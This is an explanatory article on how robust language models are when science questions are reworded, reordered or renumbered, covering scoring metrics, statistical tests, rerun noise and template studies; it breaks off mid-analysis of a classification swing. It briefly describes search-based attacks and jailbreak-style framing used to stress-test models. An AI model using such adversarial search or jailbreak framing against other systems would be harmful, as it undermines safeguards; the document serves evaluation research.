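# Adversarial robustness of language models answering questions in chemistry, biology and physics

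## Science questions and the ways their wording can be changed

Scientists, students and companies now ask language models questions in chemistry, biology and physics. A model sometimes answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, even though the science is the same. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct under such changes. Researchers measure it by making controlled changes to the model's input, called perturbations, and checking whether the answer changes. The word "adversarial" comes from work on inputs that an opponent designs to fool a model, but much of the research on science questions studies changes that any user might make by accident.

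Here is a question from introductory chemistry:

> How many grams of carbon dioxide form when 46 g of ethanol burns completely in oxygen? (A) 44 g (B) 88 g (C) 132 g (D) 176 g

Chemists count molecules in moles, and 46 g of ethanol is one mole. Each ethanol molecule contains two carbon atoms and so yields two molecules of carbon dioxide. Two moles of carbon dioxide weigh 88 g, so option B is correct. Six small changes to this question illustrate most of the kinds of changes researchers make.

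| Change | What the new version contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Complete combustion of 46 g of ethanol in oxygen gives what mass of carbon dioxide?" | 88 g, as before |
| Typo | "ethnaol" in place of "ethanol" | 88 g, as before |
| Reordered options | (A) 176 g (B) 132 g (C) 44 g (D) 88 g | 88 g, as before, but now under D |
| Another notation | "CCO" in place of "ethanol" | 88 g, as before |
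| New number | 23 g of ethanol in place of 46 g | 44 g |
| False hint | An added sentence: "A colleague is sure that it is 44 g." | 88 g, as before |

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Five of the six changes are meaning-preserving edits, which leave the correct answer unchanged. The new number is an answer-changing edit, which makes a different answer correct. The size of an edit is a poor guide to which kind it is. The typo "ethnaol" leaves the answer unchanged, but "ethanal", which differs from "ethanol" by a single letter, is another compound, and 46 g of it would give about 92 g of carbon dioxide, which is not among the options. A program that adds random typos to chemistry questions can therefore produce an answer-changing edit that its author believes is meaning-preserving.

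Paraphrasing a question can change its correct answer. The question "What mass of carbon dioxide forms when 46 g of ethanol burns completely?" has the answer 88 g. If a paraphrase drops "completely", the question no longer rules out a flame short of oxygen, in which part of the carbon ends up as carbon monoxide or soot. Added sentences can also change the answer. If the added sentence says that a colleague thinks the answer is 44 g, the correct answer is still 88 g, because the opinion has no bearing on the chemistry. If it says "Assume that half of the ethanol evaporates before it burns", the correct answer becomes 44 g. Both sentences suggest 44 g, so a model has to ignore the colleague's opinion but apply the assumption about evaporation.

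Let *y*(*q*) be the correct answer to a question *q*, *m*(*q*) the model's answer, and *q*′ the perturbed question.

- For a meaning-preserving edit, *y*(*q*′) = *y*(*q*). If *m*(*q*′) differs from *m*(*q*), at least one of the model's two answers is wrong.
- For an answer-changing edit, *y*(*q*′) ≠ *y*(*q*). If *m*(*q*′) equals *m*(*q*), at least one of the model's two answers is wrong.

So a model that answered correctly at the start should hold its answer through a paraphrase and give it up when the number changes. With a meaning-preserving edit a researcher can even detect an error without knowing the correct answer, since two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. (With reordered options the comparison has to be between the contents of the options. A model that says B before the reordering and D after it has been perfectly steady.)

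A model can be steady without being correct, for example if it answers 132 g to every version. A program that always printed "88 g" would get five of the six versions in the table right and fail only on the one with the new number. Tests made up entirely of meaning-preserving edits can therefore overstate the ability of a model that has memorised an answer, which is why some researchers also change the numbers.

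### Who chooses the edit, and what it aims at

Perturbations also differ in how researchers choose them. Fixed edits follow a rule set before the test, such as swapping two letters, reversing the order of the answer options, or replacing each compound's name with another notation. Every model gets the same edited questions, whether or not the edits cause errors. Other perturbations are found by search, where a program tries many versions of a question on a model and keeps one that the model gets wrong.

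Testing a fixed edit and searching for a harmful one can give very different numbers for the same model. Four answer options can be arranged in 24 orders. Suppose a model answers the ethanol question correctly in the original order and in 22 of the 23 others. An experimenter who picks one new order at random has a 1 in 23 chance, or about 4%, of finding the order that fails, while a program that tries them all will always find it. Applying a fixed edit to many questions estimates how often an ordinary change of that type causes errors. A successful search shows that a harmful version exists, which matters to anyone who expects deliberate attacks, but it doesn't estimate how often a well-meaning user would write that version by chance.

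Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical or biological weapons. Jailbreak-style framing is wording meant to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The ethanol question doesn't need such framing, because models aren't trained to refuse questions like that. The outcome of interest with this framing is whether the model complies, and a model can comply and still get the science wrong.

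*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), a framework built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, evaluates adversarial robustness separately from scientific safety. It treats robustness as stability under perturbations and tests it with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Scientific safety means the prevention of harmful outputs and has its own question sets on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The paper also describes an earlier benchmark, SciSafeEval, whose 31,840 items cover chemistry, biology, medicine and physics and include jailbreak tests. SciSafeEval rates models on harmlessness, on helpfulness (to catch models that are too cautious) and on how often they refuse. These ratings don't measure the share of correct answers, so they don't show whether a model answers a science question consistently when its wording changes.

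### Question formats

The format of a question determines which edits are possible and what counts as a changed answer. Multiple choice is the most common format. *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) contains 70,203 questions from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, of which about 75% are multiple-choice and another 7% are true-or-false. In about 15% the model has to compose its answer, and in the remaining 3% it has to pick out relations from a text, such as which drugs interact with each other.

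Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, and the effect of option order can be tested only in this format. Its weakness is that a model can guess correctly. Chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 25% with four options. Some correct answers are therefore lucky guesses, and the model may get the same questions wrong when the wording changes.

Numerical questions give the model no options to choose from, so guessing rarely succeeds. A researcher can change a quantity and recompute the correct answer, as long as the new values still describe a possible situation. The scorer has to set a tolerance, since 88 g and 88.02 g are the same answer for most purposes.

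Molecular questions include a molecule or ask for one in the answer, so they need a way to write molecules as text. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of characters, and one molecule has many valid SMILES strings. For example, CCO and OCC are both ethanol, read from opposite ends. The canonical SMILES is the one string that a given program always produces for a given molecule. An IUPAC name is a compound's systematic chemical name under the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. In "ethanol", "eth" stands for two carbon atoms, "an" for the single bond between them and "ol" for the attached oxygen-hydrogen group.

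CCO, OCC and "ethanol" all represent the same molecule, but they are different sequences of characters to a language model, so experiments are needed to show whether switching between them changes its answer. Scoring is also difficult when the answer is itself a molecule, because comparing raw strings would mark OCC wrong if the answer key has CCO. For these questions, Feng and colleagues average the exact-match rate with a similarity score that compares structural features of the model's answer and the answer key, so a near miss earns partial credit.

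Free-text answers are the hardest to compare because two explanations can differ in every sentence and still agree on the science. For several of their free-text tasks, Feng and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade the answers against written instructions. This makes it practical to grade many answers, but if the grader reacts to style, it can score a change in style as a change in substance.

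### Where the questions come from

Four sources supply most of the questions that robustness researchers perturb.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, so each question accounts for about half a percentage point of a model's score.

MMLU is a much larger multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The relevant parts are its college biology, chemistry and physics tests, which make up a small share of the exam.

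SciBench consists of open-ended problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Feng and colleagues count 789 of them. Many ask for a calculation, so the set is well suited to tests that change a number in the question.

MoleculeNet is a group of datasets that pair molecules with properties, such as solubility in water or the ability to cross from the blood into the brain. Researchers have to turn these records into questions with a prompt template, the fixed wording into which each question or molecule is inserted: "Can the molecule CCO cross from the blood into the brain? Answer yes or no." Feng and colleagues built part of their collection this way from databases such as PubChem, using several templates, after removing chemically invalid SMILES strings. Any score on such a task depends on the template and the SMILES string, which the researcher chooses before making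 any perturbations.

### How high clean scores stand

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed questions that a model answers correctly. On GPQA Diamond it is now close to the ceiling. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0% for the model of that name, or about 190 of the 198 questions. The same table lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, and three Claude models from Anthropic between 92.6% and 93.7%. These are each model's highest scores across the available effort settings, which control how much work it puts into an answer, so they are probably a little higher than what a user gets at any one setting.

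LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, gives a slightly higher and newer best score of 96.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the page, the score comes from a run by the research institute Epoch AI, dated 17 October 2026. The figure is second-hand, and it exceeds GPT-6 Astra's by less than one question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, from February 2026, lists 94.3% for the model in its title and between 89.9% and 92.4% for the others. The best score has thus risen by about two points, or four questions, in eight months.

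With so little room left for scores to rise, evaluators have begun to switch to other tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently of their makers, leaves GPQA Diamond out of its current index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test among "legacy evaluations", alongside MMLU-Pro, a later version of MMLU. The science part of the index now consists of 40 hard physics problems from CritPt and 70 research tasks that a model carries out at the command line. Those were also the main science tests in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November comparison of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models.

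Accuracy on the published wording doesn't show how robust a model is. Suppose two models each answer 190 of the 198 questions correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%. The first works every answer out from the science, while the second gets 40 of its correct answers by relying on having seen the published wording during training. After a careful paraphrase, the first might still get 190 right and the second 150. The clean score can't distinguish them because it covers only one wording of each question. To reduce the advantage of having seen the originals, Feng and colleagues took questions from older benchmarks, including MMLU, and had language models rewrite the text and reorder the options. A score on the rewritten questions alone still covers only one wording, so measuring robustness requires testing the same model on both versions.

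The set-up around a question may affect scores even when the question is unchanged, though the evidence is thin and comes from one person's post. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, on Google's developer forum, a user noted that Google's release pages listed scores of 82.8% and 86.4% on GPQA Diamond for two earlier Gemini models, while Artificial Analysis and the user's own runs with a public test program produced scores 3 to 4 points lower. The user suspected a different prompt, access to tools or selection of the best of several answers, but did not establish which was responsible. This gap is as large as the whole spread between the models in OpenAI's September table, and it arose without deliberate perturbation.

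Answers can also vary when the question stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) asked each model 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64%. Models that solved similar numbers of questions at least once differed in how reliably they solved them. These tasks involve images and software tools, so the figures do not apply to GPQA Diamond. The variation still means that a changed answer after a paraphrase is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording until the researcher knows how often the model's answer changes when the original question is repeated.

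## How robustness is scored and how an effect is told from noise

To score robustness, researchers record whether the model answered each question correctly in its original wording and in its perturbed wording. They summarise these records in different ways, so the same results can make a model look robust on one score and fragile on another.

### Scores for one edit

Suppose a model answers *C* of *N* questions correctly, and a researcher then applies one meaning-preserving edit to all *N*. After the edit, *L* answers go from right to wrong, *G* go from wrong to right, and *W* go from one wrong answer to another. The last column of the table gives the usual scores for an invented run on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with *C* = 180, *L* = 10, *G* = 2 and *W* = 4.

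| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | *C* / *N* | 90.9% |
| Accuracy drop | (*L* − *G*) / *N* | 4.0 points |
| Relative drop | (*L* − *G*) / *C* | 4.4% |
| Flip rate | (*L* + *G* + *W*) / *N* | 8.1% |
| Attack success rate | *L* / *C* | 5.6% |

The relative drop is the loss in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. A "10% drop" from a clean accuracy of 50% could mean a fall to 40% (10 percentage points) or to 45% (10% of the starting value), so readers need to check which measure a paper uses.

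The accuracy drop can miss changes in individual answers because gains cancel losses. If the model had lost 20 correct answers and gained 20 others, the drop would be zero, yet at least 40 answers, or 20% of the set, would have changed. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, every Diamond question 100 times after the words "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". They found no significant difference between the two wordings over the whole set, but on single questions the share of correct answers differed by as much as 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Some differences among 198 questions will arise by chance, and the published significance levels don't allow for that, but 17 of the 20 differences they list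 are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for 198 tests.

Attack success rate is calculated only over questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. When an attack tries many versions of a question, *L* includes every question for which at least one version worked. Safety studies often use the same name for the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

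### Scores for several versions

With several versions of each question, such as a dozen prompt templates, a researcher can first compute the accuracy on each version separately. Call these accuracies *A*₁ to *A*ₖ. Their spread is either the gap between the highest and the lowest or their standard deviation. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest of them, the score a user would get with the least favourable template. (Some papers use "worst-case" for the worst result on each question, which is a different and harsher score.)

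All-variants accuracy works question by question. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly in every version:

all-variants accuracy = (number of questions correct in all *k* versions) / *N*

Suppose a model scores 90% on each of three versions. If its errors are independent, it gets all three versions right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of questions. This all-variants accuracy is 90% if the model misses the same questions each time, and 70% if it misses no question twice. Worst-case accuracy is 90% in all of these cases. All-variants accuracy also depends on the number of versions. With twelve versions at 90% each and independent errors, it would be only 28%, so it can't be compared directly between studies that used different numbers of versions.

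*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer measure that needs no answer key. For each question, it divides the count of the model's most frequent answer by the number of valid versions. Nine identical answers out of twelve give a consistency of 0.75. A model that gives the same wrong answer all twelve times still scores 1.

The choice of pass mark can decide whether an edit appears to matter. Meincke and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with an instruction to put its answer in a set format. It answered about 47% of the questions correctly in a majority of the 100 runs, but only about 30% correctly in all 100. Removing the instruction lowered accuracy by 8.6 points under the all-100 standard and by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points under the majority standard, so the instruction mostly changed how steadily the model gave its usual answer.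 They also report that GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing under the all-100 standard. That comparison is misleading because they kept the baseline at 25%, and a program that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. Even with only three versions of a question, it would get all three right just 1.6% of the time.

### Unchanged reruns as the baseline

All 100 of those runs used the same prompt and a setting that should, in theory, always give the same answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. If the temperature setting is above zero, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so repeated answers differ. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

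Greedy decoding still doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The two sums differ in their last digit in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, but match in a 32-bit format. The order of additions inside a model depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers the batch size, which varies with the load on the server, the main cause of differing answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). A researcher who uses a model over the internet can't control the hardware or the batch size.

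A rounding difference matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case that Yuan and colleagues traced, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this kind of noise is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer answers have more tokens at which to diverge, so reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are more exposed.

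Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the twelve set-ups in BF16, and zero in the 32-bit format. On a 500-problem mathematics set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. Part of the contest's larger variation comes from its small size, since each problem is worth more than 3 points. Neither set contained science questions, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to science questions or to today's largest models.

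If an edit has no effect, rerun noise produces losses and gains equally often, so the expected accuracy drop is zero. Noise still raises the flip rate, because every random change adds to it, and all-variants accuracy can only fall as the number of runs goes up. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) ran nine models five times on unchanged questions, including GPQA Diamond, and counted a question as correct only if all five answers were right. Across models and tasks, this score was 10 to 20 points below the average accuracy. If a test with five paraphrases found an all-variants accuracy 15 points below the average, rerun noise alone might explain the gap.

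Researchers can tell an effect from noise by repeating the original prompt as many times as there are edited versions, with the same settings, and computing the same score on both sets.

Attack success rates need this baseline even more, because the attack starts from questions that the model has just answered correctly, some of them by luck. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time and an attack makes ten attempts with edits that have no effect, the model will still give at least one wrong answer with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An attack's success rate is therefore evidence that its edits work only if it exceeds the rate at which ten reruns of the unchanged question produce at least one wrong answer.

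### A paired test on 198 questions

In the earlier invented run, the model loses 10 correct answers and gains 2, a drop of 4.0 points. One way to judge this drop starts with the standard error of a single score, which is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*) for an accuracy *A* on *N* questions. At 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points. For the difference between two unrelated scores, it would be about 3.0 points, so a 4.0-point drop is only 1.3 standard errors, well below the usual threshold for significance.

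But the two scores aren't unrelated, since the same questions produced both. Most were right both times or wrong both times, and those carry no information about the direction of change. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, here 12 of them. If the edit made no difference, each of the 12 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 2 or fewer gains is

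(1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 79 / 4,096 = 0.019

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to get no gains, one gain and two gains. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives *p* ≈ 0.039. The drop is significant at the 5% level, though a reader who compared the two totals would have dismissed it.

The same 4.0-point drop can also be unconvincing in a paired test. If it comes from 20 losses and 12 gains, *p* is about 0.22. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies, but they could if it also reported the numbers of gains and losses.

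Larger sets make much smaller drops detectable. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) applied McNemar's test to 23 models on 15,858 MMLU questions and found that a drop of 0.9 points was significant at the 0.1% level. On GPQA Diamond, a drop of that size would be two questions. On a set of any size, a drop needs at least six changed outcomes to reach the 5% level, because five losses and no gains give *p* = 0.0625.

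Extra versions of the same question don't add as much evidence as extra questions. Twelve templates on 198 questions produce 2,376 answers, but a question that is hard in one template is usually hard in the others, so treating the answers as independent would make the standard errors too small. Kamal and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that groups all answers to one question into a cluster.

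### Testing whole sets of answers

McNemar's test needs an answer key and a set of questions, so it doesn't suit a study of a single question, or of free-text answers that don't divide neatly into right and wrong. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test for these cases. It compares many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the perturbed one, in four steps.

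1. Ask the model the original prompt *k* times and the perturbed prompt *k* times.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute how similar the answers are in pairs. Pairs of two original answers form the distribution *P*₀, which captures how much the model varies without any edit. Pairs of one original and one perturbed answer form *P*₁.
3. Measure the distance between *P*₀ and *P*₁. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. This distance is the effect size, *T*.
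4. Pool all 2*k* answers, split them at random into two groups of *k*, and compute the distance again as if the first group were the original answers. Repeat this *B* times. The *p*-value is (1 + the number of splits with a distance of at least *T*) / (1 + *B*).

The fourth step works because, if the edit has no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are interchangeable, and the true split should look like any random one. If 4 of 999 random splits reach *T*, then *p* = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The random splits reuse existing answers, so they require no further calls to the model. A researcher who tries six edits should also apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by six, from 0.05 to about 0.008, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

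In a demonstration, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question after instructions such as "Act as a doctor" and "Act as a comedian". For GPT-4, now an old model, the comedian instruction had an effect size of 0.32 (*p* < 0.001), while the doctor instruction had an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant. Rerun noise alone can evidently produce an effect size of 0.22, so an effect size is hard to interpret without its *p*-value.

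The test can also show whether a model changes its answers when it should. Rauba and colleagues gave models patient descriptions and made some edits that should not change the medical advice, such as a new name, and others that should, such as a different cholesterol level. They compared how often the test detected a change after each kind of edit. Phi-3 did best when they limited false alarms to 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when the limit was 5%.

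The similarity measure is the weak point for science questions. Two explanations that differ only in ending with "44 g" or "88 g" may have similar embeddings, even though only one can be correct. The choice of embedding model can also change the result. In one of the paper's comparisons, the doctor instruction had no significant effect with one embedding model and a highly significant effect with three others.

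Since the procedure accepts any similarity function, a researcher with multiple-choice questions could score a pair of answers as 1 if both choose the same option and 0 otherwise. This score can miss a change in the model's answers. Suppose a model chooses A half the time and B half the time on the original prompt, but always chooses A after the edit. Two original answers agree about half the time, and so do an original and a perturbed answer, so *P*₀ and *P*₁ look alike. Repeating the test with the prompts' roles swapped would reveal the change, because the perturbed answers always agree with one another.

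### Sensitivity that comes from the scorer

A model's score can change even when its answer does not. If a template numbers the options 1 to 4 and the scoring program looks for a letter, a correct "3" may be marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from this kind of mistake. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each and scored the answers in two ways. The older method used fixed rules. On multiple-choice sets, it compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without reading a written answer. On one set of reading questions, it counted matching words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit against a key of "50 years". In the newer method, a second language model received the question, the key and the written answer, and judged whether the answer matched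 the key.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. With rule-based scoring, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. On a sample of GPQA Diamond answers, the judge model agreed almost perfectly with three human annotators. Rule-based scoring was about as stable as the judge on a mathematics benchmark whose rules accept equivalent expressions, so it may also be adequate for numerical problems in physics and chemistry.

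So an early report of a large spread across templates is suspect if the answers were scored with rigid rules. The evidence is weaker for GPQA Diamond than for the school questions, though. Hua and colleagues measured the correlation between model rankings under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the four open models, the average correlation on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.15 with rules to 0.50 with the judge. Their headline value of 0.90 also includes three commercial models that they hadn't scored with the rules. Rankings tend to be more stable when some models are clearly stronger than the rest.

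Their human annotations are harder to reconcile with this argument. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 Diamond questions under all twelve templates, and the verdict was the same every time on only 52% of the questions. On the other 24, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues take their agreement figures as a sign that templates hardly matter, which is true of total accuracy, where gains and losses cancel, but not of single questions. They didn't rerun unchanged prompts as a baseline, so some of these changes may be noise between runs. The questions were also very hard for Gemma-2, a 2024 model, and a stronger model's results would probably vary less.

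The argument also does not apply to edits to the question itself, because all twelve templates changed only the instructions and the layout around it. Kostić and colleagues edited the questions and tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy on MMLU fell by 9.3 points after synonym substitution and by 1.8 points after changes in sentence structure. Both tests used the same scorer and prompt format, so a fault in either is unlikely to explain the difference between the two drops.

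Scoring can still distort recent results. In the study by Kamal and colleagues, consistency on questions with a fixed answer was 0.94 under paraphrase but only 0.49 when the order of the options changed. They report converting replacement labels such as "1" back to the original letter, but they don't describe the same conversion for reordered options. Without it, part of the low figure would be an artefact, because a model that kept its answer would be marked inconsistent when the letter for that answer changed.

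### Drops in chemistry, biology and physics

A model whose accuracy drops 5 points in chemistry and 3 points in physics isn't necessarily more fragile in chemistry. The two tests may differ in chance level, how far the score could fall, how strongly the questions were edited and how many questions there were.

Chance level depends on the question format, which differs between the sciences. In the SciKnowEval collection described earlier, Feng and colleagues use multiple-choice and true-or-false questions to test whether models can identify molecular properties, and chance on the true-or-false questions is 50%. Their 302 physics problems from qualifying exams require a written answer. They also converted open-ended calculation problems from SciBench into multiple choice, so the same physics problem can have a chance level near zero in one benchmark and well above zero in another.

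Headroom here means how far a score can fall before it reaches chance. A model at 60% on yes-or-no questions has 10 points of headroom, and one at 90% on four-option questions has 65. A 5-point drop uses up half of the first model's headroom and only 8% of the second's. Dividing the drop by the headroom (clean accuracy minus chance) makes the two drops comparable. However, the result becomes erratic when clean accuracy is close to chance, and a targeted attack can push a score below chance.

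GPQA Diamond has a chance level of 25% throughout, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes, but headroom can still differ by science. Balachandran and colleagues found in early 2025 that all their reasoning models scored more than 25 points higher on the physics questions than on chemistry and biology. The gap between physics and chemistry must have shrunk since then, because the best models now get 190 of the 198 questions right. Even if all 8 errors were in chemistry, the chemistry score would be less than 9 points below the physics score.

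Edits with the same name can also differ in strength. Kostić and colleagues measured average drops on MMLU of 7.7 points for synonym edits and 1.6 for sentence-structure edits across 23 models. Both kinds of edit were supposed to preserve the meaning, but in one of their examples, a psychology question, the synonym program changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of any theory. Such a program can do more damage in a science with more fixed technical terms, and a larger drop in that science would then reflect the edits as much as the model.

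Sample size is the biggest problem for biology. Balachandran and colleagues count 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology. The last column of the table shows the smallest drop that can reach the 5% level in McNemar's test, which is six losses and no gains.

| Science | Questions | One question is worth | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Smallest significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
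| Chemistry | 93 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 6.5 points |
| Physics | 86 | 1.2 points | 3.2 points | 7.0 points |
| Biology | 19 | 5.3 points | 6.9 points | 31.6 points |

Suppose that after its questions are paraphrased, a model misses six chemistry questions and two biology questions it had answered correctly, and gets none right that it had missed. Its accuracy drops by 6.5 points in chemistry, which is significant (*p* = 0.03), and by 10.5 points in biology, which is not (*p* = 0.5). A paper that reported only which drops were significant would suggest that the model is fragile in chemistry and robust in biology. To claim a difference between the two sciences, a researcher has to test the difference between the drops directly, and with 19 biology questions that test could detect only a very large difference.

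## Experiments that reword the question or reorder the options

The mildest meaning-preserving edits change only the question's wording, the instruction around it or the order of the answer options. Much of the early evidence on option order comes from now obsolete models, but the wording experiments include models from 2025 and 2026.

### Reordering the options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions, including the high-school chemistry part of MMLU. For each question, they used the answer key to look for an order of the options that made the model right and another that made it wrong. They then calculated how accurate each model would be if every chemistry question came in its least or most favourable order.

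| Model | Least favourable orders | Original order | Most favourable orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 71.9% | 90.1% |
| InstructGPT | 16.3% | 44.8% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 got about 48% of the questions right in every order of the answer options and about 10% wrong in every order. On the other 42%, whether it was right depended on the order.

No user would see accuracies this extreme, because the search picks the least or most favourable order separately for each question. A program that always chose option A would score 0% in the least favourable orders and 100% in the most favourable ones. InstructGPT's gap of 66 points is closer to that program's gap of 100 points than to the gap of zero expected from a model unaffected by order. Some of each gap may also come from random variation between repeated runs.

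A model can favour a position in the list, such as the last, or a label, such as the letter A. Reordering the options under fixed letters can't separate these two preferences, because the first option is always labelled A. Replacing the letters with numbers or symbols while keeping the order the same isolates the effect of the labels.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right and also favors certain positions in the list. In support, they report that the gap was larger on sets where the models made more errors. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which order had changed the answer. That figure is hard to interpret because they don't report the same figure for the other questions.

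They also had GPT-4 rank the options, then kept only its top two, in their original order. On high-school chemistry, the right answer was in the top two for 74.4% of the questions, yet accuracy fell from 71.9% to 65.5%. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 is biased toward certain positions. But GPT-4 would also have done badly if it couldn't tell the two remaining options apart, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from position.

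Kostić and colleagues cite three later studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which the order of the options or the choice of labels affected scores and rankings. In 2026, Kamal and colleagues compared the effects of changing order, labels and wording in one experiment with models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The table gives the models' average consistency (the share of versions of a question that receive a model's most frequent answer) on three sets of questions with fixed answers: MMLU, the school science questions of ARC, and a set on cultural knowledge.

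| Edit | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 |
| New option labels | 0.827 |
| New option order | 0.485 |

The models were thus more sensitive to labels than to paraphrases. The figure for option order is less certain, because it may include the scoring artefact described in the previous section.

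The kind of edit significantly affected consistency for all four models on both ARC and MMLU. Which dataset was more affected is less clear, because the test values that the paper gives for each dataset as a whole are identical to those in its appendix for Gemma alone, so one of the two tables is probably mislabelled. The paper names the models only by family, so their recency is unknown and the size of the order effect in the leading models of late 2026 remains uncertain.

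### Four templates for each chemistry task

That study paraphrased only the instruction, not the question. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) did the same for chemistry on a larger scale, testing 23 models on a benchmark of 4,484 examples in 33 task settings. Most were open models, many of them specialised in chemistry, and three were commercial models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6-Luna.

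The tasks fall into eight groups.

- Description tasks ask about a molecule's structure, such as how many rings it has.
- Classification tasks ask whether a molecule has a property, such as toxicity.
- Design tasks ask for a molecule that fits a name, a picture or a description.
- Analytical tasks are questions about chemistry or about a passage from the literature.
- Regression tasks ask for a measured quantity, such as solubility.
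- Computation tasks include balancing equations and calculating molecular weights.
- Mechanistic tasks ask for the product of a reaction or for its starting materials.
- Relational tasks compare molecules, for example by weight.

For each task with interchangeable instructions, Inae and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro write ten prompt templates. They checked by hand that all ten had the same objective, inputs and expected output, and used the first four. Some tasks, such as the literature questions and yield predictions, appear only in their original wording. Every model received the same system prompt and answer-format instructions, with no worked examples.

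Accuracy varied most on ClinTox, a set of 148 molecules. The model has to say whether each one failed clinical trials because of toxicity. One of the four templates is "Did the compound represented by {SMILES} fail clinical trials due to toxicity?" and another is "Classify the molecule {SMILES} with respect to clinical trial toxicity." Across the templates, Llama3's accuracy ranged from 0.095 to 0.905, GPT-5.6-Luna's from 0.236 to 0.899, and that of Falcon, an older open model, from 0.095 to 0.824.

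### How a default answer produces an 81-point swing

These swings may occur because the model gives every molecule the same label and the wording changes which label it gives. That is a simpler explanation than the model understanding chemistry in one wording but not in another. An accuracy of 0.095 on 148 molecules is 14 correct answers, and 0.905 is 134, which add up to 148. If the set contains 134 molecules with one label and 14 with the other, a program that always gave the first label would score 0.905, and one that always gave the second would score 0.095.

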